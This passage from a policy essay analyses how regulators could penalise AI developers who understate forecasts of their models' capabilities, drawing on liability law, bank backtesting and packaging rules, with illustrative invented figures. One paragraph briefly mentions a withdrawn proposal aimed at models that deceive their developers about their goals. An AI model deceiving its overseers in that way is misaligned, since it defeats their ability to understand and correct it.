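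B(x) − F(x)L(x)

At x*, the level of risk that is best for society, taking slightly more risk changes this average at the rate

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

Under a vague standard, a company that takes less care expects not to be held liable for some of the extra harm, which encourages it to take too little. But taking less care also raises its chance of having to pay for all the harm, which encourages it to take more care than it should. Either effect can be larger, so a vague standard can make companies reckless or overcautious.

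The second term exists because liability jumps at the threshold of due care. If a court always reconstructed the reasonable forecast perfectly, a developer that declared exactly that forecast would owe nothing, while one that declared slightly less would owe the penalty for the whole miss, which averages $39.9 million.

A law can remove the jump by charging only for the part of the miss that better forecasting would have avoided. If a developer declared 8 hours when a reasonable forecast was 16, and the model reached 32, the full miss is two doublings and costs $200 million, but better forecasting would have avoided only the first doubling. Calfee and Craswell find that when courts charge only this increment, uncertainty never makes people too careful. It can still make them too careless, because they may escape liability and would pay almost nothing for a slight violation.

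Their result also implies that the usual formula for a fine, which divides the harm by the chance of punishment, is correct if the court charges only the increment. If the court charges for everything, the right multiplier is always smaller than the formula's, and sometimes less than one.

### A court that errs by half a doubling

Suppose a court hears both sides' experts and estimates the reasonable forecast with a standard error of 0.5 doublings (another invented figure). It finds fault when its estimate exceeds the declaration by more than some margin. For a developer that shaded by s doublings and a margin of k, the chance of a finding of fault is

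Φ((s − k) / 0.5)

The margin here allows for the court's own error, unlike a tolerance band, which excuses small misses. The last column gives the declaration with the lowest total of average penalties and duties, assuming that the developer's median forecast is 16 hours and that a developer at fault pays the basic penalty on its whole miss.

| Margin in doublings | Court faults an honest developer | Court faults one that shaded by a doubling | Cheapest declaration |
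|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | about 21 hours |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 84.1% | about 17 hours |
| 1 | 2.3% | 50% | about 13 hours |

With no margin, the court catches nearly every developer that understated its forecast by one doubling, but it also faults honest developers about half the time. With a margin of one doubling, it rarely faults an honest developer but lets off half of those that understated. The last column shows both of Craswell and Calfee's effects, with the developer declaring more than it expects when the court is harsh and less when it is lenient.

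Uncertainty also costs the developer money. If the court allows no margin, the developer does best to declare 21 hours, but still pays about $13 million on average in penalties and extra duties. It would pay nothing extra if the court never erred. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that for reasons like this, large companies will accept less favorable rules as long as they are clear.

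Better evidence helps more than any choice of margin, which is the best argument for the sealed file. If good records halved the court's standard error to 0.25 doublings, a margin of 0.5 would give a 2.3% chance of faulting an honest developer and a 97.7% chance of catching one that shaded its forecast by one doubling.

### Hindsight bias

The calculation so far assumes that the court's errors don't depend on how the model turned out, but the judge knows the result. People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. After a model reaches 64 hours, a judge can easily see the one trial run that pointed upwards as an obvious warning and forget the nine that didn't.

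Hindsight could lead courts to punish developers for bad luck, which the fault rule is meant to excuse. Suppose hindsight moves the court's estimate halfway from the reasonable forecast towards the measured result, and the margin is one doubling. An honest developer whose model overshot by one doubling would then face a 16% chance of a finding of fault, compared with 2.3% without hindsight. The chance would rise to 50% after an overshoot of two doublings and 84% after three.

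A court shouldn't ignore the result completely, because a surprisingly strong model is some evidence that there were visible signs of its strength beforehand. In this example, a statistician would weight each piece of evidence by the inverse of its variance. The variance is 0.25 for the experts' reconstruction and 1 for the result, so the result gets a fifth of the weight.

One remedy is to have outside experts make their own forecast from the developer's file before anyone knows the result. Asking them years later is less reliable, because they will already know roughly what models of that generation could do. Early forecasts mean paying for a review of every training run, including those that never lead to a dispute, but there are few frontier runs and the stakes are high.

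### Bad luck, delay and not looking

Fault-based liability has its clearest advantage in a year when an unexpected advance upsets many developers' forecasts at once. When OpenAI's o3 model far exceeded earlier scores in mathematics, a rival that had forecast a low score a month before would not have been at fault. OpenAI would have been at fault if it had made the same forecast, because it knew about its own method. A fault test can penalize only OpenAI, whereas strict liability charges both developers the same amount for the same error.

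But the process is slow. In Europe, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it. The American states must bring a civil action. A frontier model may be obsolete before such a case ends, and a penalty imposed years later probably has less effect on the managers planning the next training run.

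The regulator also depends on records that the developer writes and keeps. Running fifty trial models gives the other side fifty results to quote, and a developer can avoid creating that evidence by guessing instead. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* describes a similar problem with harm caused by AI systems, where the companies best placed to foresee the harm currently have the least incentive to look. Rane wants courts to ask whether a company did its due diligence or was willfully blind.

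If liability for forecasts required knowledge, a developer that never checked its forecasts could never be liable. This is a strong reason to make negligence the basic standard, since it treats failing to check as a fault. Knowledge can still justify a higher penalty rate, as fraud does in tax law.

Even a negligence rule gives a developer a reason to run trials only until it has clearly done enough to satisfy a court. Further trials do not reduce its penalty and may turn up an awkward result, whereas under strict liability every trial that narrows the spread of its forecasts lowers its average penalty. Staff may also learn to voice their doubts by phone instead of in writing, which would leave both the developer and the regulator with a poorer record of what went wrong.

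## Tolerance bands that leave small misses unpunished

Fault inquiries are slow and depend on the developer's records, so a regulator will want to hold few of them. In the running example, half of all honest forecasts turn out too low, mostly by a small amount. With a tolerance band, the regulator excuses these small misses without investigating their cause, and the penalty for larger misses rises with their size. Some designs add a middle zone, where the regulator asks questions before imposing any penalty.

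The example band is 1.645 doublings wide, though estimating the right width from real forecasts is a separate problem. If honest errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, 95% of honest results fall below its upper edge. For a developer that declares 16 hours, the band extends to about 50 hours, a little over three times the declared length.

A miss inside the band can still be dangerous. A model that handles 45-hour tasks needs the precautions for tasks of that length, even if its developer honestly declared 16 hours. The band should therefore waive only the penalty, and the developer should still have to take those precautions.

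### Charging the excess or the whole miss

The law must specify whether a developer whose miss exceeds the band pays for the whole miss or only for the part beyond the band. The second option works like an insurance deductible. The table applies the basic rate of $100 million per doubling to a declaration of 16 hours, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Measured length | No band | Band, excess only | Band, whole miss |
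|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 hours | 161 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 hours | 167 | 2.7 | 167 |
| 64 hours | 200 | 35.5 | 200 |
| 128 hours | 300 | 135.5 | 300 |

In the last column, the developer's penalty rises by $167 million when the measured task length goes from 49 to 51 hours, a difference too small for any current test to detect. A 20% correction like METR's in March 2026 would reduce 51 hours to 41 and cancel the whole penalty.

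If the law charges only the excess, the same correction is worth $2.7 million, so neither side has much reason to fight over the test when a model is near the edge. With a cliff, a developer just above the edge would be willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on lawyers and statisticians to get its model remeasured.

The cliff deters more at the same rate because it raises the penalty for every large miss. But a legislature can get the same effect by charging the excess at a higher rate.

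### How supervisors test banks' loss forecasts

Bank supervisors have used tolerance bands for forecasts since the 1990s. Each day, a bank that uses its own risk model forecasts a trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. Higher forecasts require the bank to hold more capital, so it gains by forecasting too low, much as an AI developer does.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has supervisors count "exceptions", the days on which a bank's loss was larger than its model forecast, over 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate model should produce two or three. The Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version that took effect in January 2023, sorts the counts into three zones and sets a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement in each.

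| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The fifth exception raises the multiplier by 13%, and the later steps are much smaller, so this schedule also has a modest cliff. The increases are meant to correct the forecast. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers losses on only 98% of days, and the extra capital should bring the bank back to roughly 99%. If losses follow a bell curve, that requires about 13% more. The Committee also allowed for fatter tails when it chose the steps.

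The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability that accurate and inaccurate models will produce each number of exceptions. The figures below are grouped by zone.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.7% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
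| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee rejected a single threshold because no cut-off would both fail few accurate models and pass few inaccurate ones. If supervisors failed every model with five or more exceptions, they would fail 10.8% of accurate models and still pass 43.9% of those that cover only 98% of days. If they waited for ten exceptions, they would almost never fail an accurate model, but they would pass 77.9% of those that cover only 97%. The Committee therefore put a zone between the clear cases and told supervisors to ask for more information about models that fall there.

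The original rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), called the middle zone yellow. The Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", but the capital requirement for a bank in this zone goes up unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound.

To help with that judgment, the Committee listed possible causes of an exception. If an overseas office misreported its positions or someone miscalculated volatility, the increase should apply. If markets suddenly became far more volatile and nearly every bank's model failed to predict it, the increase may not be appropriate. An AI regulator could distinguish coding mistakes from industry-wide surprises in the same way.

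The increase is automatic in the red zone unless a major market shift causes many exceptions in a short time. The supervisor may then require the bank to update its model quickly instead. The Committee wanted supervisors to allow this only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

Two smaller banking rules would also suit AI. If a bank can't produce the loss or the forecast for a given day, that day counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by withholding data. And a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to calculate its capital with the supervisors' standard formula instead of its own model. A developer that kept missing its forecasts badly could likewise lose the right to declare them, and a regulator could base the developer's duties on computing power instead.

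### One large run a year

A bank makes 250 forecasts a year, whereas a frontier developer may complete one large training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers submit evidence of expected capabilities before such a run. It describes these runs as expensive, lengthy and preceded by a lot of planning, so developers won't do many more of them to get better statistics.

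The Basel rule doesn't work well with so few forecasts. For other sample sizes, the amber zone begins at the smallest number of exceptions that an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. With a single forecast, an accurate model has a 99% chance of no exceptions, so the amber zone would begin at zero, and a developer whose forecast held would still face questions. A clean record would first count as green after six forecasts, or six years at one run a year.

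One adjustment is to use forecasts that should fail more often, because each result then provides more information. *Multivariate Residual Estimation Risk* (2026) adapts the Basel zones to 20 quarterly observations and includes a version in which the estimates should hold only 51% of the time. Having developers declare their median forecast would have a similar effect, since the result should exceed it half the time. But a frontier developer could take 20 years to produce even 20 results.

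Another approach is to require many predictions about each model. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a 2023 proposal, would have developers predict how likely their model is to produce each possible next word or word fragment on a few hundred prompts supplied by the government. A developer would pass if its average error stayed within a fixed tolerance.

Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of the luck. However, the test measures how well developers can predict a model's text, not how well they can predict its capabilities. Commenters pointed out that a developer could also train the model to be artificially predictable on such prompts. The proposal mainly addressed the danger that a model might deceive its developers about its goals. The author stopped believing in that danger and withdrew the proposal in March 2024.

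The remaining option is to use the size of the single miss, which Basel's count mostly ignores. The 1996 framework treats a loss far above the forecast as more worrying than one slightly above it, but leaves supervisors to judge how much the difference matters. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, tested a more systematic method that checks each day's loss against several levels, so that a large loss exceeds more of them than a small one. In simulations, tests with four or more levels were much better at detecting faulty models than the usual count at one level. The size of a loss is useful even to a supervisor with hundreds of results, and an AI regulator with one result has little other evidence.

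Basel's percentages can be converted into doublings. The amber zone begins at 1.645 doublings, the 95% point and the edge of the example band. The red zone begins at 3.72 doublings, the 99.99% point, or 211 hours for a developer that declared 16. A developer that deliberately understated its forecast by one doubling would land in the red zone about once in 300 runs, so for a single forecast, nearly all the useful cases fall in the amber zone.

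It is also hard to tell from the miss alone whether a developer was honest. A result falls beyond the band for 5% of honest developers and 26% of those that shade their forecasts by a doubling. If one developer in ten shades its forecast this way, 63% of the developers beyond the band are honest. This is a strong reason for the regulator to hold an inquiry before accusing a developer.

### Short-weight packages

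Food companies face a similar problem when they fill packages. They print a quantity on the label, but the amount their machines dispense varies, and they save money by putting in slightly less. The European Union has regulated this since 1976, and EUR-Lex's *Council Directive 76/211/EEC* (2019) gives the current text. The directive applies to packages from 5 grams to 10 kilograms that carry the e-mark, an optional mark by which the packer guarantees the quantity.

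The directive fixes a tolerable shortfall for each size, from 9% for the smallest packages to 1.5% for those above a kilogram. A 500-gram bag may be 15 grams short. Packers have to meet three rules:

1. The packages must contain at least the labelled quantity on average.
2. Only a small share may fall short by more than the tolerable amount.
3. No package that falls short by more than twice that amount may carry the mark.

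The directive doesn't say how small the share has to be. In its *Guidance for the Harmonised Implementation of Council Directive 76/211/EEC as amended* (2024), WELMEC, the association of European authorities for legal measurement, interprets it as at most 2.5% of packages. WELMEC also says packers should design their process so that no more than one package in 10,000 falls below the absolute limit by chance. For the 500-gram bag, at most one in 40 may weigh less than 485 grams, and almost none less than 470.

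The first rule stops packers from exploiting the other two. Without it, a company with a precise machine could fill every bag to 486 grams and stay within the band. AI developers could similarly exploit a tolerance band by declaring slightly too little every time. A rule on the average miss would address this, but it needs several results. If a test on the average has a 5% chance of failing an honest developer, it would have a 26% chance of catching one that under-declares by one doubling after one model. After four models, that chance would rise to 64%, assuming independent errors.

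Since the tolerance is the same for every packer, a company with an imprecise machine has to overfill its bags. If the weights of its 500-gram bags have a standard deviation of 10 grams, the company must aim for about 507 grams to stay within the absolute limit. With a standard deviation of 5 grams it could aim for exactly 500, so it has a reason to buy a better machine. If a regulator widened the band for each developer with a poor forecasting record, those developers would have no such reason to improve their forecasts.

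Inspectors also have a middle zone, in which they take a second sample before deciding. For example, they weigh 50 packages from a batch of 2,000. They accept the batch if no more than two are defective (short by more than the tolerable amount) and reject it if five or more are. If three or four are defective, they weigh another 50 and reject the batch if the total reaches seven. A batch with 2.5% defective packages fails this check about 1.5% of the time, and one with 10% fails about 83% of the time.

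When a result lies near the edge of the tolerance band, an AI regulator can test the same model on more tasks to reduce the measurement error. More tests don't show whether the result was due to luck in the training run, and the regulator can't ask for another 50 runs to find out. It has to look at how the developer made its forecast instead.

The directive also requires much more precise measurement than an AI regulator could achieve. An inspector's measuring error may not exceed a fifth of the tolerable shortfall. For the example band, that limit would be about a third of a doubling, but METR's intervals often extend a full doubling each way.

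### Tolerance ranges during training

*Certified Safe* (2024) is the AI proposal closest to a tolerance band. It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft. Any developer planning to use more than 10^26 operations in training would first need authorization from a federal agency. In its application, the developer would have to predict the model's performance, for instance on benchmarks, at various checkpoints during training, and give a tolerance range and supporting evidence for each prediction. The predicted capabilities would determine the safety and security measures for the run.

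During training, the developer would test the model at each checkpoint. A result outside the range would have consequences that depend on how serious it looks:

- The developer revises its forecasts for the rest of the run.
- If the revised forecasts are significantly higher, it has to strengthen safety and security.
- In extreme cases, an oversight board can halt training, for example if a model matches the best existing models a third of the way through the run and is still expected to improve substantially.

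The board could also halt a run if the new forecasts would probably have led it to refuse authorization. *Certified Safe* sets no fines, but it argues that the prospect of delay would discourage low forecasts and the cost of unnecessary precautions would discourage high ones. Unlike a fine, a delay comes while precautions can still help, and a developer can't escape it by going bankrupt. But the board would decide case by case, so a developer couldn't predict the penalty for a miss of two doublings.

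Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If the result at each of ten checkpoints had an independent 5% chance of falling outside the range, an honest developer would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure is lower, because a model that is ahead of its forecast at one checkpoint will probably be ahead at the next. A false alarm does little harm, because the first response is only a new forecast.

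A more serious weakness is that the applicant proposes its own ranges, and a wide range makes a penalty less likely. The agency would examine the evidence for the ranges, but *Certified Safe* accepts that wide ones may be reasonable for novel models, which are also the hardest to check.

A regulator could make wide bands expensive for developers by requiring precautions for capabilities at the top of the band. *Certified Safe* partly does this with a "safety buffer" that protects against capabilities somewhat beyond those expected. In the running example, precautions for a further 1.645 doublings would cost the developer $33 million, but the model would then have adequate protection anywhere inside the band.

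*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies the idea of a middle zone to capability itself. Technical teams in a government-run AI project would have to report certain capabilities to its leaders. The reporting level would be well below the level that triggers a pause, and it should be especially low while tests remain immature. A regulator would need both these levels and a tolerance band, because the levels don't depend on forecasts and would catch a dangerous model that the band would miss if its developer had predicted its abilities perfectly.

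### What a band does to deterrence

The effect of a band on the average penalty follows from the formula used for strict liability. With shading of s doublings, a band of w and a spread of σ, the average part of the miss beyond the band is

average excess = (s − w) × Φ((s − w)/σ) + σ × φ((s − w)/σ)

With the example band, the average excess is 0.021 doublings for an honest developer and 0.157 for one that shades by a doubling. The table gives the resulting penalties in millions of dollars. The last two rows use a higher rate, set so that shading adds as much to the penalty as it does without a band.

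| Design | Rate per doubling | Honest developer pays | Shading developer pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No band | 100 | 39.9 | 108.3 | 68.4 |
| Band, excess only | 100 | 2.1 | 15.7 | 13.6 |
| Band, whole miss | 100 | 10.3 | 58.3 | 48.0 |
| Band, excess only | 504 | 10.5 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| Band, whole miss | 142 | 14.7 | 83.1 | 68.4 |

If the regulator adds a band, charges only for the excess beyond it, and keeps the same penalty rate, shading becomes profitable because it adds $13.6 million to the average penalty but saves $20 million in duties. A legislature that adds a band as a concession to industry, without changing anything else, could remove most of the deterrent.

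Raising the rate about fivefold restores the original difference of $68.4 million, and the honest developer pays $10.5 million on average instead of $39.9 million. This works because large misses are much more common among developers that shade their forecasts. A developer that shades by a doubling pays 2.7 times as much as an honest one without the band, and 7.5 times as much with it. Charging for the whole miss deters shading equally well, but honest developers pay more, $14.7 million, and the cliff remains.

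The higher rate also keeps most of the incentive to forecast well. A developer that cut its spread from 1.0 to 0.7 doublings would save $9.4 million per model, compared with $12 million under strict liability.

However, the honest developer now owes nothing 19 times in 20 and an average of $211 million the other time. The standard deviation of its penalty is $62 million, slightly more than the $58 million under strict liability, although its average penalty overall is much lower. A miss of three doublings would cost $683 million. Legal maximums and bankruptcy would therefore weaken this design sooner than they would weaken strict liability at the basic rate.

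The advantage also shrinks if common shocks are likely. In the earlier example with a shock one year in ten, the honest developer's average penalty rises to $29 million with the band and the higher rate, compared with $49 million under strict liability. In a shock year, the developer would pay $266 million on average, rather than the $200 million it would pay without a band. So a band with a high rate needs something like Basel's exception for a major shift in the markets.

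The honest developer's average penalty would fall further if the regulator investigated only results outside the band and penalized only developers it found at fault. Suppose it judges as accurately as the earlier court with a margin of half a doubling, which faulted 15.9% of honest developers and 84.1% of those that shaded their forecasts by a doubling. If hindsight doesn't affect its judgment, the average penalty at the higher rate falls to $1.7 million for the honest developer and $66 million for the shading one. The difference, about $65 million, is nearly as large as under strict liability, and only one honest developer in 20 would face an inquiry.

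These figures hold only if developers don't change their declarations in response to the band. They have a reason to change them, because penalizing only the excess over 1.645 doublings is the same as penalizing the whole miss on a declaration 1.645 doublings higher.

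## Setting the width of the band from few and related forecasts

The example band of 1.645 doublings assumes that the regulator knows the spread of honest errors exactly. A real regulator would have only past forecasts and their results, and probably few of them.

### From past errors to a band

Suppose a regulator has ten honest forecasts of task length, each made about a year before the test. In doublings, the results minus the forecasts are −1.3, −0.9, −0.5, −0.2, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.9 (invented figures). It could set the band in six steps:

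1. Choose an acceptable rate of false penalties, here 5%. This is a policy choice, because a lower rate also lets off more developers that shade.
2. Collect past errors for the same kind of test and the same time ahead. Forecasts made six months ahead can count if the regulator scales their errors up, by about 1.4 under the earlier model of how errors grow.
3. Correct for average bias. These ten errors average 0.2, so the regulator adds 0.2 doublings to the band.
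4. Estimate the upper quantile. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, so on a bell curve 95% of them fall below 0.2 + 1.645 × 1.0, or about 1.84 doublings.
5. Add a margin for sampling error, since ten forecasts give only a rough idea of the average and the spread. Replacing 1.645 with 2.91 raises the band to 3.10 doublings.
6. Update the band once a year, and apply the new width only to later declarations.

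If a developer declares 16 hours, the band ends at 57 hours after the fourth step and 137 hours after the fifth. The margin for sampling error therefore more than doubles the task length a model can reach without a penalty.

### What a short record costs

The figure of 2.91 is a one-sided tolerance factor. If many regulators each set a band this way from ten forecasts of their own, 95% of them would get a band that covers at least 95% of honest errors. For n past forecasts with a bell-curve spread, the factor is

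k = t / √n

where t is the 95th percentile of the noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√n. The table assumes that the past errors happen to average zero with a standard deviation of one doubling, and that this is also the truth.

| Past forecasts | Factor | Top of the band for a 16-hour declaration | Honest developer lands beyond it | Developer shading by a doubling lands beyond it |
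|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 295 hours | 0.001% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 2.91 | 120 hours | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 2.40 | 84 hours | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| 30 | 2.22 | 75 hours | 1.3% | 11% |
| 100 | 1.93 | 61 hours | 2.7% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 50 hours | 5% | 26% |

When the band is set from ten forecasts, a developer that understates its forecasts by a doubling exceeds the band with about one model in 36. If the law charged only for the excess, the rate would have to be about $2 billion per doubling to make that much understatement unprofitable, compared with $147 million per doubling if the data were unlimited.

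A regulator that left out the margin and used 1.645 with ten forecasts would penalize 7.6% of honest developers on average, instead of 5%. In about one case in ten, the forecasts would happen to produce a band so narrow that it penalized 17% of honest developers or more.

A compromise is to aim for a false-penalty rate of 5% on average over all the records the regulator might have had. With ten forecasts, this requires a factor of only 1.92, and a developer that shades by a doubling falls beyond the band 18% of the time. The choice between the two factors should depend on the consequence of a miss. If the penalty is automatic, honest developers have a good claim to the stronger guarantee. If a miss only starts an inquiry, 1.92 seems enough, because a careful developer can still clear itself.

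### Medicare's allowance for small groups

Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, also bases a threshold on statistical variation. It pays bonuses to groups of doctors and hospitals that keep their patients' costs below a benchmark. A few very sick patients can change a small group's average cost, so a group may seem to save money purely by chance. The law requires a threshold that accounts for "normal variation" and depends on the number of patients, according to *Methodology for Determining Shared Savings and Losses Under the Medicare Shared Savings* (2011) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

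In one edition of the program's technical rules, CMS sets this threshold, called the minimum savings rate, at 3.9% of the benchmark for a group with 5,000 patients and 2.0% for one with 60,000 or more. *Statistical Uncertainty in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (DeLia, Hoover and Cantor, 2012) explains that the agency derived the threshold from the chance of rewarding a group that had saved nothing.

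| Patients | Minimum savings rate | Intended chance of a false reward | Implied standard deviation | Chance of an undeserved penalty with a flat 2% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.9% | 10% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 5% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 50,000 | 2.2% | 1% | 0.9% | 2% |

The fourth column is calculated from the second and third, assuming a bell curve. It halves when the number of patients quadruples, as expected if patients' luck is independent. But the thresholds also reflect a policy choice. If every group had faced a 5% chance of a false reward, the smallest groups would have needed to save 5.0% and the largest in the table only 1.6%.

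The last column comes from DeLia and colleagues' analysis of groups that had agreed to share losses as well as savings. The original rules gave all of them a flat 2% band, so a group of 5,000 whose spending was exactly on target had a one-in-four chance of owing money. But under the sliding scale, a group of 5,000 that truly saved 3% would go unrewarded 62% of the time, compared with 20% for a group of 50,000.

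The current federal regulation, eCFR's *Calculation of shared savings and losses under the BASIC track*, lets groups that share losses choose before they start whether to have no band, a fixed band of up to 2%, or one that depends on their size. The band is the same width in both directions, so a group that wants more protection against losses also has to save more before it earns a bonus. An AI developer offered such a choice would always take the widest band, unless a wider band also required it to take more precautions.

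Medicare's method works because luck averages out across a large group of patients, but an AI developer has no equivalent for a single training run. More past forecasts would show the regulator how large honest errors usually are, but would not make the next error smaller.

### Ranking past errors

The tolerance factors assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve. A regulator that doesn't want to assume any particular shape can set the band at the largest past error, but it then needs 59 forecasts to be 95% confident that the band covers 95% of honest errors. The chance that all n past errors fall in the lowest 95% of honest errors is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. With ten forecasts, the regulator could be only 40% confident. Five developers that each train one large model a year would take about 12 years to produce 59 results, and a single outlier could then set the band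 for every developer.

Conformal prediction makes a weaker promise from less data. If the next error comes from the same process as the n past ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when someone ranks them all by size. With 19 past errors, the next one therefore has a 1-in-20 chance of being the largest, so a band that ends at the largest past error has a false-penalty rate of 5%. In general, the band ends at the past error with rank

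⌈(n + 1) × 0.95⌉

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 39 past errors, for example, it ends at the 38th. With the ten errors in the example, the best the regulator can do is use the largest, 1.9 doublings, which gives a false-penalty rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

This guarantee needs 19 errors rather than 59 because it holds only on average over possible records. In 38% of such records, a band as wide as the largest of the 19 errors covers less than 95% of honest errors.

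The method also requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change how probable they are. A record with small errors in the early years and large ones later would fail this condition, as would one that mixed six-month and two-year forecasts. AI progress could easily violate this condition, since a new training method can make every later model harder to predict from earlier ones.

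The regulator can at least check for this, as Zhang and colleagues did for their line of the best attainable scores. They took the line to need refitting if more later models exceeded it than intended. But they had about 7,000 saved models. With five results a year and a 5% target, the regulator would expect one result beyond the band every four years, so it could take a long time to notice that the band had become too narrow.

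The regulator could also adjust the band automatically after each result. If it widens the band by 0.19 doublings after every result beyond it and narrows it by 0.01 after every result inside, the band settles where about 5% of results exceed it. This method doesn't require exchangeability, but it widens the band only after results have exceeded it. After a shock of two doublings, it would take about ten penalties to widen the band by the same amount. It also rewards the industry for large misses, because each one reduces the penalty for the next.

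### Fat tails

Assuming a bell curve matters more when the regulator wants false penalties to be very rare. In the earlier example with a shock one year in ten, errors average 0.2 doublings, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if the regulator knows both figures exactly but wrongly assumes a bell curve.

| Intended false-penalty rate | Band from a bell curve | Actual false-penalty rate | Band the regulator needed |
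|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.84 doublings | 6.7% | 2.08 doublings |
| 1% | 2.53 doublings | 2.6% | 3.03 doublings |

A 5% target is therefore fairly safe against this mistake, and a 1% target is not.

It would be worse if the regulator's record contained no shocks, which has a 35% chance of happening over ten years. The regulator would then estimate a spread of 0.8 and set a band of about 1.32 doublings. In the next shock year, 80% of honest developers would land beyond it. No formula can infer shocks from data that contain none, so the regulator should probably widen the band by judgment or write an exception for shock years into the rules.

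### Forecasts that fail together

A shock also makes a record less informative than it looks. Suppose six developers each file one forecast a year for five years, and half the variance of their errors comes from surprises that all six share. If ρ is the correlation between errors in the same year and m is the number of forecasts a year, n forecasts tell the regulator about as much about the average error as this many independent ones:

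n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n = 30, m = 6 and ρ = 0.5, the forecasts are worth about 8.6 independent ones. As a rough guide, the regulator should therefore use the tolerance factor for nine forecasts, 3.03, instead of 2.22 for 30. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't help much, because the forecasts for any one year are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or two in this case, however many the regulator collects.

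The regulator needs forecasts from many different years more than it needs forecasts from many developers. A record from a single year is especially misleading because all the forecasts share the same surprise, so their errors differ only through each developer's own luck. Those errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.71 doublings instead of 1. A 95% band based on that figure would be 1.16 doublings wide and would penalize 12% of honest developers over the long run.

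### Subtracting the shared surprise

The regulator can allow for shocks by subtracting them from each developer's miss instead of widening the band. Suppose independent forecasters predict the capabilities of the year's other frontier models, and those models exceed the forecasts by 1.5 doublings on average. A developer whose model exceeds its declaration by 1.8 doublings then pays for only 0.3 doublings, which is $30 million at the example's rate instead of $180 million.

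The idea comes from economics. Bengt Holmström's 1982 article *Moral Hazard in Teams* concludes that judging workers against one another is useful only if they face some of the same uncertainty, because then one worker's results help the employer estimate how much luck affected another's. Andrei Shleifer's 1985 article *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* applies a similar idea to regulated monopolies such as local utilities. The regulator bases each company's price on the costs of comparable companies elsewhere, so a company keeps the savings when it cuts its own costs and can't raise its price by being wasteful.

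Shleifer's scheme depends on leaving a company's own costs out of its benchmark. The equivalent for AI is that the forecasters must be scored on other companies' models. If they forecast the developer's own model, the measured result cancels:

(measured − declared) − (measured − outside forecast) = outside forecast − declared

A developer with a secret breakthrough could then declare whatever the outsiders expected and owe no penalty, however powerful its model turned out to be.

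Subtracting the average also makes shading easier to detect, provided the errors have enough in common. Suppose half the variance is shared and the average comes from five other models whose remaining errors are independent. The spread of an honest developer's score then falls from 1 to 0.77 doublings. The 95% band can shrink from 1.645 to 1.27 doublings, and a developer that shades by one doubling exceeds it 36% of the time instead of 26%. But if the errors had nothing in common, subtracting the average would only add the other models' errors to the developer's own, and the spread would rise to 1.10 doublings. With five comparison models, the method helps when more than a sixth of the variance is shared.

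One objection is that a model declared at 16 hours that reaches 56 can do the same damage whether or not its competitors also exceeded their forecasts. The danger may even be greater when every developer has too few precautions in the same year than when only one does.

The usual reply is that, as with a tolerance band, the developer still has to take the missing precautions, and only the penalty shrinks. This is a good reply if the penalty is meant to discourage careless and dishonest declarations, but a weaker one if it is also meant to make developers hesitate before starting a run that nobody can predict, which was a main argument for strict liability. A developer that pays nothing for shared surprises has less reason to prepare for them. One compromise is to charge the shared part at a lower rate. At a quarter of the normal rate, the developer in the example would pay $67.5 million.

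Relative scoring has two other weaknesses. If a handful of developers all shade their forecasts by the same amount, and the benchmark comes from their own declarations, none of them has a relative miss. And if other models fall short of their forecasts by a doubling, a developer that hit its own forecast exactly would owe $100 million, because subtracting the others' shortfall gives it a relative miss of one doubling. The law should never charge a developer for more than its actual miss.

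### Food assistance and the national error rate

The US food-assistance program, SNAP, combines a relative standard with a statistical test. States decide which households qualify and how much they get, and the federal government has paid for the benefits. Reviewers check a sample of cases every year to estimate each state's payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits.

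eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance* sets out when a state has to pay for its errors. There must be a 95% statistical probability that its rate exceeds 105% of the national rate, and this must happen for at least the second year in a row. The state then owes

total benefits × (error rate − 6%) × 10%

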